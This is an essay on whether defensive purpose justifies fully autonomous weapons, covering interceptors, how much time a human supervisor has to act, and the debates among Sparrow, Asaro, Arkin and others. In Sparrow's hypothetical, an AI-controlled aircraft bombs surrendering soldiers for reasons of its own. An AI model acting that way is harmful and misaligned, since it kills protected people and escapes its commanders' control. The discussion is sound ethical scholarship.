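# Does defensive purpose justify fully autonomous weapons? The debate among ethicists and just war theorists

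## What defensive autonomous weapons do, and what "defensive" can mean

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human action. The most widespread kind is defensive. Many armed forces rely on guns and missile launchers that detect an incoming rocket, shell, missile or drone and destroy it in the air, sometimes faster than a person could approve the shot. Shooting down a munition or drone in flight is called interception. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen traced the technology to an American system of the Second World War and counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences.

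Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 2000s about whether a machine should ever select what, or whom, to attack. One worry is the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes a wrongful death and nobody can fairly be blamed. Interceptors meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon but trouble people much less. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, argue for a wide ban but would still let some interceptors operate on their own. Interceptors might be treated more leniently because they protect someone, fire at objects, and usually have a person watching them. It is hard to tell which of these features matters morally, partly because the interceptors now in service tend to have all three.

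### The test for autonomy

Much of the debate uses the U.S. Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines it as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version had "a human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human". The removal changes little, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

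The test is who selects the target. The department defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, though it may track them, rank them and steer itself towards them. The same hardware can be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending partly on how a military chooses to operate it, and many interceptors can switch between modes. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The company marketed it as needing only a supervisor, but in the field an operator reportedly made the final decision on each target.

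A weapon can count as autonomous even when a person supervises it, so separate terms help describe what the supervisor can do. In supervised autonomy, the machine selects targets and fires while a person watches and has enough time to stop it. In full autonomy, no person approves an engagement or has a workable chance to stop it, so a weapon with a stop button is still fully autonomous if nobody could press the button in time.

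The U.S. Department of Defense normally requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and requires senior approval again before the weapon enters service. It waives these approvals for operator-supervised weapons, such as interceptors, that engage materiel (objects, not people) in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Because the waiver requires a defensive purpose, an object as target and supervision together, it does not show which one its drafters considered decisive. The weapon need not protect people, however, since a separate clause covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

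In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the 2023 text that contains this wording. That deadline has passed, and it is unclear whether a new text has replaced it.

### From launch to interception

Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, is the example ethicists cite most often. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how it works. Officers enter the area they want to protect before any rocket is launched. When the system detects a launch, it tracks the rocket and predicts its path. It fires an interceptor missile if the rocket threatens the protected area, and otherwise does not fire. An operator can in principle override the launch, but has only a split second to do so.

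Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that Iron Dome is autonomous in practice, whatever its controls allow, because operators will generally be unwilling to overrule the machine and often unable to. Boulanin and Verbruggen's description is more reassuring. They write that air defences have one mode in which an operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires by itself within set limits, while a supervisor "can always abort the attack if necessary". Iron Dome's mode depends on how near and how serious the threat is. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since Boulanin and Verbruggen describe what the controls permit, while Amoroso and Tamburrini describe what a person can do with them in the time available. But if Amoroso and Tamburrini are right about how little an operator can do in that time, Iron Dome is fully autonomous in its faster mode, and the presence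 of a supervisor cannot justify its use.

Phalanx, an American gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence, works on the same principle at shorter range. Its control system checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits the crew can adjust. These checks do not identify the object, so militaries generally load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into their air defences during operations to mark out zones where firing is safe. Electronic friend-or-foe checks are uncommon on such short-range guns, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen.

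Amoroso and Tamburrini class MANTIS, a German system, with Iron Dome as reactive and anti-materiel, meaning that it targets objects, not people. Whether a weapon is anti-materiel depends on what its users let it shoot at. On a ship, Phalanx can also engage fast attack craft, which are boats that usually have crews. Its land-based version, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this difference to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong target or harming bystanders.

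### How much time a person has

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a long-standing critic of autonomous weapons, sorted human control into five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
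4. A program selects the target, and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects the target and attacks with no person involved.

Autonomous weapons begin at level 4. Amoroso and Tamburrini add the condition that the time to veto at this level must be short "but still manageable". They do this to exclude Iron Dome and similar systems from level 4, because they consider a veto that nobody can use illusory. With this condition, level 4 matches supervised autonomy and level 5 matches full autonomy.

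The levels are harder to maintain when there is little time to respond. In an illustrative case that describes no real system, a missile 3 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres per second, arrives in 10 seconds. If the radar and computer need 2 seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor must launch at least 4 seconds before impact, the operator has at most 4 seconds to look, understand and answer. That is tight but perhaps possible for someone alert with a single missile on the screen.

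Forty drones flying at 50 metres per second would cross the same distance in 60 seconds. A single operator would have 1.5 seconds for each drone, before allowing for the time the machinery needs. An operator who takes 3 seconds over each approval would approve shots at only twenty drones before the other twenty arrived. In general, one person who must approve every shot has *d*/(*vn*) seconds per target, where *d* is the distance, *v* the speed and *n* the number of targets. More operators help if they can divide the airspace between them without confusion.

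A decision to halt the firing does not shrink in this way, because one command stops every later shot. If the system fires once every 1.5 seconds and the supervisor needs 6 seconds to notice that a rescue helicopter has entered the zone and press the button, the system fires four shots in that time. The supervisor can save the helicopter only if it was not among those first four targets. So even when a mass attack comes too fast for a person to approve every shot, a person may still be able to halt the firing. The U.S. Department of Defense requires roughly this in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon. Operators must be able to terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is a weaker requirement than being able to prevent each mistaken shot.

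The single missile is in one respect the harder case, because the operator has the same 4 seconds whether the system requires approval or allows a veto. Switching from approval to veto only means that if the operator hesitates, the interceptor launches instead of the missile getting through.

At still shorter ranges, neither option is available. Active protection systems shoot down anti-tank missiles just before they reach a vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a report that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical missile only if the enemy fires it from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can stop one fired from within 10 metres. Nobody can supervise individual engagements at that speed. The crew can switch the system off, but that protects bystanders only from later shots. Longer-range defences are slower. The British Rapier, for instance,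 takes 6 seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

People can make bad decisions even when they have enough time to decide. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending combat aircraft and decided to fire. Boulanin and Verbruggen conclude that human supervision can itself cause errors when training is poor or the display is too complex to read quickly. The case is a reason not to assume that human approval prevents mistakes, though it is little evidence of how a machine would have performed without human control.

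### Three things "defensive" can mean

A weapon can be called defensive because of the war, the task or the target. The state using it may be fighting in self-defence. The weapon may protect a ship, a base or a town from an attack in progress, a task soldiers carry out in every war, whoever started it. Or it may target munitions in flight rather than people.

"Defensive" can describe the war, the weapon's task or its target. It describes all three when a state under unlawful attack uses Iron Dome against a rocket headed for one of its towns. Usually it describes only some of them. If the same state sends bombers against the invader's barracks, the war is defensive, but the task and the target are not. A Phalanx on an invader's destroyer has a defensive task and, when it fires at a missile, a defensive target, but the war is one of aggression. A sentry gun at a border post has a protective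 task, but it fires at people. A weapon that aims at objects isn't necessarily defensive either. The Israeli Harpy is a drone that goes out to find enemy radars and destroy them.

Only the first sense concerns who is in the right, and examining the weapon cannot settle that. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that whether a state's resort to force is lawful depends on who uses it, against whom and why, not on the type of weapon. They add that permitting autonomous weapons might still make unlawful wars more likely. An engineer or an officer can check the task and the target, but a claim of self-defence is harder to check, since both sides in most wars make it.

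### Just cause and the rules of conduct

Just war theory divides these questions into jus ad bellum, which concerns the decision to go to war, and jus in bello, which governs how a war is fought, regardless of which side is in the right. Two jus in bello rules apply directly to interceptors. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

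A rocket in flight is a military object with nobody aboard, so shooting at it easily satisfies distinction, provided the target really is a rocket. Proportionality still matters because falling fragments can hit civilians. As of 2017 the United States had never fielded an active protection system, and Boulanin and Verbruggen list the danger to nearby civilians and friendly troops among the military's reasons for not fielding one.

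In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the standard modern statement of the traditional view, Michael Walzer argues that a just cause does not loosen these rules, so the victims of an invasion are as bound by distinction and proportionality as the invaders are. He judges the war and the conduct of the war separately. In his view, because soldiers on both sides threaten one another, each may attack the other and each owes civilians the same restraint. Political leaders are responsible for the aggression, and a soldier who follows the rules in an aggressive war does no wrong by fighting. Walzer allows one exception, the "supreme emergency", in which a community faces a catastrophe on the scale of a Nazi victory.

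Jeff McMahan rejects the symmetry in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that people do not lose the right not to be attacked merely by posing a threat. A police officer who draws a gun on a murderer threatens him, but the murderer gains no right to shoot first. People become liable to attack when they are morally responsible for a wrongful threat, and soldiers who resist aggression pose no wrongful threat. Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are therefore generally not permitted to kill them, however carefully they spare civilians. Their attacks also fail the proportionality requirement, because progress towards an unjust victory is not a good that could outweigh the harm. McMahan makes exceptions, chiefly for stopping the other side from committing wrongs such as attacks on innocent civilians. Defenders of the traditional view reply that soldiers often cannot know whether their war is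 just and have little choice about serving. McMahan holds that such facts may excuse a soldier but do not make the killing permissible. He also distinguishes morality from law, and accepts that the law of war should for now treat both sides alike.

Suppose an invader sets up a missile shield over its own troops. The implications drawn here from Walzer's and McMahan's views are inferences, not claims that either made about such shields. On Walzer's view, the shield's crew may intercept whatever comes at them, just as a crew on the invaded side may, and the only open questions are whether they have identified the target correctly and where the debris will fall.

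McMahan's view is harder to apply because interception kills nobody, so lacking permission to kill does not directly forbid it. His reasoning still seems to count against it. If the incoming missile is a justified attack on soldiers who are liable to it, stopping the missile frustrates a justified defence and keeps the invasion going. The system then contributes to a wrong even when it hurts no one, and if debris injures a civilian, no legitimate gain offsets the harm. The answer changes if the missile is heading for a town in the aggressor's own country, where most people are not liable to attack. Protecting them looks permissible even for the side in the wrong.

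Neither verdict depends on whether a machine or a person launches the interceptor. For McMahan, though, much depends on whether the officers tell the system to protect a barracks or a town, and they make that choice without time pressure, before any rocket is in the air.

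## Sparrow and Asaro: why a machine should not decide to kill

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at The New School in New York, helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. Both argue for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, but for different reasons. Sparrow's first argument is about who would be responsible for a wrongful killing, while Asaro's is about whether a person decided on the killing at all. Neither was writing mainly about missile defence, and it isn't obvious how far their arguments apply to it.

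### The surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that there was no malfunction and no confusion about orders. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and acted for reasons, perhaps because guarding prisoners would have been too great a burden, or to frighten the soldiers looking on. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the machine does it.

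Sparrow's main premise is that fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He treats this as a rule of jus in bello, or else as a precondition for applying such rules, since the principle of distinction means little if nobody can be identified as having breached it. He argues that killing people when no one has to answer for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why they were killed. A practical worry is that war crimes cannot be prosecuted if no one can identify the culprits. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to find someone responsible.

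Sparrow thinks it is fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the military that the system might attack the wrong targets, the military accepted that risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices that its makers could neither predict nor control. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

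Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells may land off target and is responsible for any deaths they cause. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for existing weapons. He rejects it for a machine that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does. He thinks punishing the officer becomes less fair as the machine becomes more autonomous.

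Sparrow argues that the machine itself could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Damaging a robot or docking its wages would count as punishment only if the robot could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would owe it amends if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war in place of a soldier would put one person at risk instead of another, since its death would matter as much as the soldier's.

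Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them to fight do not fully control them, yet the children understand too little to bear the blame. Sparrow is disturbed by agents that make choices for which nobody is answerable, not by their unreliability, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons will also be too independent for anyone to fully control but unable to bear responsibility themselves. An army could still punish the commanding officer, but it would risk an injustice to someone who had no control over the killing.

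### Can someone answer for the machine?

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of this argument but deny that punishing a commander must be unfair. A president or general could agree in advance, as a condition of office, to take the blame for whatever the robots do, an agreement they call a "blank check". A ship's captain already answers for some acts of the crew that the captain did not cause, and someone who freely accepts such terms has little reason to complain later. Champagne and Tonkens add that nobody should deploy the robots unless someone accepts this responsibility.

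Consent does seem to deal with the unfairness to the officer, but it may not give the victims what Sparrow thinks they deserve. Suppose a volunteer offers to serve a murderer's sentence. Accepting the offer may not wrong the volunteer, but the volunteer did not commit the murder and cannot tell the family why the victim died. The general who signed is closer to the crime, having chosen to deploy a weapon that might kill unlawfully. But a general who made that choice recklessly is to blame even without signing, and when the choice was careful, the signature mainly provides someone to punish.

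Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already divides responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits their autonomy. If autonomous weapons operate within it, he says, responsibility for what they do falls on their creators and on their civilian and military superiors. This works fairly well for a mistaken interception, because investigators could ask who wrote the software, who chose the area to protect and who loaded the civilian flight paths. It helps less with Sparrow's aircraft if everyone above it did their job properly. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, adds that an officer can delegate the authority to use force only to another responsible person, whom the officer must then oversee, and a machine at the bottom of the chain is not such a person.

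Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's example of child soldiers against him. They grant that children can create a gap in responsibility when they act on their own. Two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in Britain in 1993, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, no one was fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller hold Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings carried out by children in the Lord's Resistance Army, the rebel group he led, which abducted and armed children in Uganda and neighbouring countries. They argue that people who give a dangerous task to someone not competent to do it are responsible for the result, as are people who give such a task to a nearly autonomous robot.

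Simpson and Müller also argue that it is sometimes permissible for nobody to be to blame for a death. A well-built bridge may collapse in the kind of heavy rain that comes once in 300 years. If making the bridge stronger would have wasted resources, the deaths are nobody's fault. They call the reliability that engineers ought to achieve the "tolerance level". A military robot need not be perfectly reliable, they argue, but it must put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. They compare the robot to a dam, which exposes the villagers below to a new danger, that it will burst, but still leaves them better off if it reduces their overall risk of drowning.

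These two arguments cover different cases. The Kony argument concerns reckless deployment. But when a careful officer deploys a thoroughly tested machine, Simpson and Müller accept that a wrongful death may leave nobody to blame, though someone may still owe compensation. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much the machine's failure resembles a bridge collapse. When Sparrow's aircraft bombs prisoners for reasons of its own, the failure looks much more like a crime. An interceptor that mistakes an airliner for a missile is closer to the bridge, and perhaps closer still to the dam, because the people under its debris are often the people it protects.

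Robillard argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that a weapon either is a moral agent or is not, with no middle ground. If it is, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy, and switching it off might wrong it. If it is not, the people involved are responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted differently. Harm that nobody could have foreseen is an accident, like any other equipment failure.

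This does not adequately answer the case of child soldiers, who are agents to some degree without being fully responsible. But Robillard seems right about a machine with no agency at all. A reader's comment below his post raises a more practical difficulty. When software that learns from data can fire without approval, so many people may have contributed so indirectly to an outcome that investigators cannot work out whom to blame, even if someone is responsible.

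Champagne and Tonkens note that Sparrow's argument covers few robots. It applies only to robots that are sophisticated enough to choose their own ends but unable to suffer. It no longer applies to a robot once firm limits are placed on what that robot can do.

### The argument from respect

Sparrow makes a similar concession in *Robots and respect* (2016). He now suspects that the responsibility argument depends on a "richer and more demanding" notion of autonomy than the one he uses in this article, and he says that some weapons in development seem likely to have no agency. He also thinks machines could reliably identify military targets in restricted settings, such as undersea warfare. He still wants to explain why sending a robot to kill people might be wrong even if it kills only legitimate targets.

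He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". Nagel argued that even in war, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be aimed at the other as a subject and show an attitude to that person, not merely to the situation. On this view, distinction is a form of respect, because a soldier who spares civilians recognises their claim not to be attacked.

One version of Sparrow's argument says that this relationship is missing when a machine selects the target, since nobody decides that the person should die. Sparrow believes this thought lies behind much of the public unease, but he objects that it treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relationship holds between the victims and the officer who launched it. The officer may not know who the victims will be, but the same is true of an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates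 1,000 kilometres away.

He therefore turns to what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the enemy's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to allowing robots to kill, and takes it to mean that most people see their use as deeply disrespectful. He admits that relying on convention makes the case weaker than critics of these weapons might like. He accepts that the objection "will eventually lapse" if the campaign for a ban fails and people get used to killer robots, as they did to artillery and submarines.

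Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to autonomous weapons. Jenkins and Purves, in a reply to Sparrow also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), call the supposed moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Sparrow can answer that conventions may bind people for as long as they last, as conventions about the treatment of corpses do. The survey is weaker support for his view, because people may oppose killer robots because they expect them to malfunction, and that would be little evidence that they find the robots disrespectful.

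### A human decision each time

Asaro argues that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision about those lives "in each and every use of force". His argument does not depend on the machine having its own reasons or on the public finding it repellent. He wants a treaty based on this principle. Such a treaty would be unusual in arms control because it would regulate how people decide to use a weapon instead of banning a particular device or its effects.

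Asaro argues, in part, that the laws of war require judgement. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, a soldier has to judge whether a civilian's act is likely to do enough harm, whether it would do so directly, and whether it is meant to help one side against the other. Asaro doubts that software can make such judgements, but he would object even if it could. He compares the decision to kill to a trial, where due process gives people the right to question how a rule applies to them and to appeal to human understanding. A computer that delivered verdicts would take that right away, however few errors it made. If a machine ever distinguishes civilians from combatants better than soldiers do, Asaro thinks it should advise the soldiers.

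War is not much like a trial, however, because soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants without considering each one's case, and artillery crews often never see the people they kill. Read strictly, Asaro's principle would make much ordinary warfare wrong. A looser reading might let one decision cover everyone in an area, but then an officer who releases an autonomous weapon where there are only enemy troops seems to have made the decision Asaro asks for.

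Asaro counts a person's approval as a decision only if the person has training, good information and enough time to deliberate, and is accountable for the result. Someone who has to approve targets rapidly as they appear on a screen "may be no better than an automaton", and he considers it unethical to design a system that puts people in that position. By this standard, an operator with 4 seconds to judge an incoming missile hardly makes a decision, even if the missile cannot be stopped without the operator's approval.

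### How far the arguments reach interception

Sparrow concluded in 2007 that it is unethical to deploy weapons with sophisticated artificial intelligence unless someone can be held responsible for their decisions "where these might threaten human life". An interceptor might fire on an airliner, so a defensive purpose and an inanimate target do not exempt it from his argument. A gun such as Phalanx is exempt because it is simple. It runs a few preset checks and has no reasons of its own, so the officer who switches it on is responsible for it, much as a commander is responsible for artillery.

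Sparrow thought in 2007 that having a human approve each use of lethal force would also avoid the problem, but only in the short to medium term, because he expected combat to become too fast for people to take part in some decisions. Interception at the shortest ranges is already too fast for people to take part.

By 2016 Sparrow had explicitly distinguished automatic from autonomous weapons. The usual test for autonomy is whether a weapon selects its own targets. Sparrow added that the weapon must be complex enough that, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He added this condition partly to exclude automatic systems, giving Phalanx as an example. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition has no such condition, so a gun he considers automatic can count as autonomous under that definition.

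Newer interceptors may no longer count as automatic. If a system has learned from data to tell drones from birds and light aircraft, even its engineers might not know why it fired at a particular object. It would then seem to meet Sparrow's 2016 definition of an autonomous weapon, though he does not discuss such a case. That alone would not make it wrong to use, because his argument from respect concerns the humanity of the people under attack, and an uncrewed drone has nobody aboard. Bystanders are harder to exclude from the argument, because Sparrow connects respect with proportionality as well as distinction. But officers who choose the protected area and plan for falling debris have arguably given bystanders due consideration before the system fires.

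His later comments suggest the same view but do not settle the matter. In Ethics & International Affairs' *EIA Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), he describes his concern as "machines that decide who to kill". He also finds it plausible that machines would be better than people at telling, in a split second, whether a radar signal comes from a fighter, a civilian aircraft or a missile. This is a judgement about accuracy, and he does not say that automatic missile defence is permissible.

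The difficulty with Asaro's argument is that his definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than his principle. The principle concerns the taking of human lives, but the definition covers any system that can select targets and start using "potentially lethal force" without direct human supervision and involvement. An interceptor missile is potentially lethal, so a battery that fires by itself falls under the definition even if it never hurts anyone. In his 2012 article, Asaro names some automatic defence systems as precursors of autonomous weapons. He also lists anti-ballistic missile defences among the borderline cases that a treaty might cover or exempt, but does not say which he favours.

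Asaro was more definite eight years later. In Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), an interview he gave while a spokesperson for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, he said of missile defences that "we're not really trying to ban" them, because they are primarily anti-missile systems and do not target people, or vehicles and buildings with people inside. This describes what the campaign wants and is not a full moral argument, but his reason concerns what the systems target. He does not appeal to the protection they provide or to the person watching them. Supervision would have been an awkward reason for him to offer, given his view of rushed approval.

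This exemption does not follow so easily from his principle. Nobody can be certain before firing that a shot will kill no one, so a rule that protects lives must account for risk. If any risk to life requires a considered human decision, the principle rules out very fast interception wherever civilian aircraft fly or people live below. If a small enough risk does not, Asaro needs a threshold, and his 2012 article gives none. In his 2020 remarks, he avoids the problem by judging a weapon by what it targets. By that test, a Phalanx may fire on its own at a missile but not at a crewed attack boat, even if both are about to sink the ship.

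## Arkin's case for autonomy, and defensive weapons aimed at people

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed judging autonomous weapons against the record of human soldiers, a threshold of the kind that Asaro's principle lacks. In articles published between 2010 and 2015, he argued that autonomous weapons could eventually break the laws of war less often than people do. He never expected them to be perfect, but he argued that if they made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers, they would save civilians who would die under a ban. The U.S. Army Research Office funded part of his work.

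### Soldiers as the standard

Much of Arkin's case rests on how badly people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cites a 2006 report by the U.S. Surgeon General's Office on soldiers and Marines in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had unnecessarily damaged property or hit or kicked a non-combatant. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. Angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

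A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until the target is clear. It feels no fear or anger, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Arkin thinks it could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to read new information as confirming what one already expects, which he believes contributed to the Vincennes disaster. Robots working beside soldiers might also record and report crimes. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), Arkin adds that armies might be morally required to use such machines if they outperformed soldiers.

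But a lower error rate does not guarantee fewer deaths. If soldiers kill 1,000 people, 20 of them civilians, and robots in the same campaign kill 3,000 people, 30 of them civilians, the robots' error rate is half as high but they kill ten more civilians. Arkin himself cites interviews with 400 American troops of the Second World War, only 15 percent of whom had fired at the enemy in an engagement, though 80 percent had the chance. Historians dispute that figure, but if soldiers sometimes hesitate to fire, their reluctance protects people a robot would shoot.

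The advantage Arkin lists first, that a robot does not need to protect itself, also matters least in a defensive weapon that guards people. If a robot searching a village waits too long, the army loses a machine, but if one guarding a barracks waits too long, the people asleep inside may die.

### The ethical governor and its limits

Arkin's proposed safeguard is the "ethical governor", software that sits between the program controlling the robot and the weapon itself. The name comes from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. When the control program proposes to use lethal force, the governor runs a series of checks:

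1. It turns sensor data into simple statements, such as whether the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and whether there is a hospital nearby. Commanders set the required certainty before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the robot's orders require force in this situation. If they do not, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the shot.
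4. It looks for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least damage to the surroundings. If every option would do too much damage for the target's military value, it blocks the attack.

If commanders required 95 percent certainty that a man was a combatant and the robot calculated only 90 percent, it would not fire, though it might move to get a better view. The weak point is the certainty estimate. If the sensors identify a farmer carrying a metal pipe as a rifleman with 99 percent certainty, the robot can kill him even when every later check works as intended. Arkin's laboratory tested a prototype only in simulation, and he listed telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems.

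For this reason he wanted narrow limits on their use. Arkin (2015) recommended autonomous weapons only for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone. He would use them in high-intensity wars between states but not against insurgents, so that they would encounter fewer civilians. He wanted them to fight alongside soldiers, with people able to override them. He supported a moratorium until research had settled whether they could protect civilians better than soldiers do. These limits make his proposal safer but weaken his evidence, because the survey describes troops fighting an insurgency, and he would not use the robots in that kind of war.

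Arkin's argument does not depend on a weapon being defensive. Guarding a perimeter is defensive, but clearing a room usually means entering a building to attack whoever is inside. If robots did that with fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers, his argument would support using them, even in an offensive. It would also count against a defensive weapon that performed worse than a human crew. Arkin mentions Phalanx and the Patriot missile system, but as evidence that autonomous weapons already exist and that a ban would be hard to enforce. He compares such a ban to Pope Innocent II's prohibition of the crossbow in 1139.

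Arkin says the override would ensure meaningful human control, the degree of human judgement over force that morality or law requires. But if robots are valuable partly because they process information faster than people, as he also argues, a supervisor will often be too slow to correct them. Sparrow adds that a robot designed to refer hard cases to a human must first recognise them, which can take as much ethical judgement as deciding them.

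### Is better than a soldier good enough?

Sparrow accepts that soldiers often behave badly but denies that their behaviour sets the standard. Suppose troops typically kill three civilians for every ten combatants. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two for every ten is not excused because others do worse. Sparrow argues that the standard is perfection where innocent lives are at stake, and that Arkin's comparison works only if the total number of civilian deaths is all that matters.

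This argument is persuasive about individual soldiers, who can refrain from murder, but less so about the people who send them. An army may demand perfect conduct from everyone, but a general who sends 10,000 troops into a city can predict that some will commit crimes. If it is wrong to deploy a force that will foreseeably kill some civilians unlawfully, the objection applies to human troops too. Sparrow could answer that a soldier who murders disobeys the general, whereas a robot's errors are a property of the weapon the general chose.

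Some defenders of robotic weapons say that civilians would prefer the more accurate weapon. Sparrow replies that an army coerces villagers when it makes them choose between two dangers it created. This objection applies better to an attacking army than to a defending one. People who live behind a border post face a danger that someone else created, so their preference for a more accurate machine deserves more weight. The defensive purpose therefore justifies risks to the people being protected, but it does not justify killing whoever the gun is aimed at.

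Sparrow also objects that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear, clearly ranked rules. The number of civilian deaths an attack may risk depends on what destroying the target would achieve, what other means are available and what would happen if the army waited. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* (Martin, 2025) likewise describes proportionality as a complex judgement that depends on context. Sparrow adds that whether a killing is murder depends on intention, rights and legitimacy, and he doubts that a machine can behave ethically without understanding why murder is a great evil.

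Arkin holds that a robot does not need a person's full moral faculties to outperform soldiers on a narrow mission. That seems right for simple prohibitions, since a robot can follow a rule against firing near hospitals without understanding murder. Proportionality is harder, because the governor needs some measure of how much a target is worth. Sparrow wrote in 2016, before large language models made software much better at interpreting context, so his doubts about what computers can do are weaker now, though his point about understanding still stands. In a 2026 Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, he said it was hard to get too worried about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He found it easier to see "something off" about a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing targets.

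### Where machines can recognise their targets

Sparrow strengthens Arkin's case by conceding that machines might even prove better than people at recognising targets in some restricted settings. These include undersea warfare, air combat, attacks on air defences and counter-artillery fire, in which an army shoots back at the guns shelling it. Recognising surrender and injury remains difficult even there. A ship that has lost its guns and is struggling to stay afloat, for example, may look much the same on radar as one still fighting.

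In all of Sparrow's examples, sensors can recognise the targets and few civilians are likely to be among them. The concession does not depend on whether the weapon is defensive. Counter-artillery fire may protect a town, but destroying air defences often clears the way for bombers. The concession also does not depend on the absence of people, since guns, ships and aircraft usually have crews.

A weapon that correctly recognises an object can still kill civilians if the people who launch it choose the wrong kind of object. In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone sent towards a petrol station killed three Ukrainian civilians. Sparrow told Jacobin that its makers had essentially designed it to home in on gas and that someone had chosen the station, so he doubted that it was fully autonomous. Better sensors would not have saved the civilians if the drone hit what it was built to find.

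### Less reason to kill

In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Nathan Wood raises another objection, which would apply even if robots performed as well as Arkin hopes. He supposes that they aim better than soldiers, judge faster and can safely take more risks. He then applies the principle of necessity, which forbids harm that a military aim does not require. A soldier who only wounds an enemy, or moves closer to be sure of a shot, may die as a result. A robot has no life to lose, so it could aim for the legs or take the enemy's rifle away. If disabling people is enough to win, killing them is wrong, so lethal robots become harder to justify as robots improve.

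In support, Wood cites the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which bans weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which treats disabling enemy soldiers as enough for victory. He concludes that robots should normally avoid lethal force and ask a person whenever killing seems necessary.

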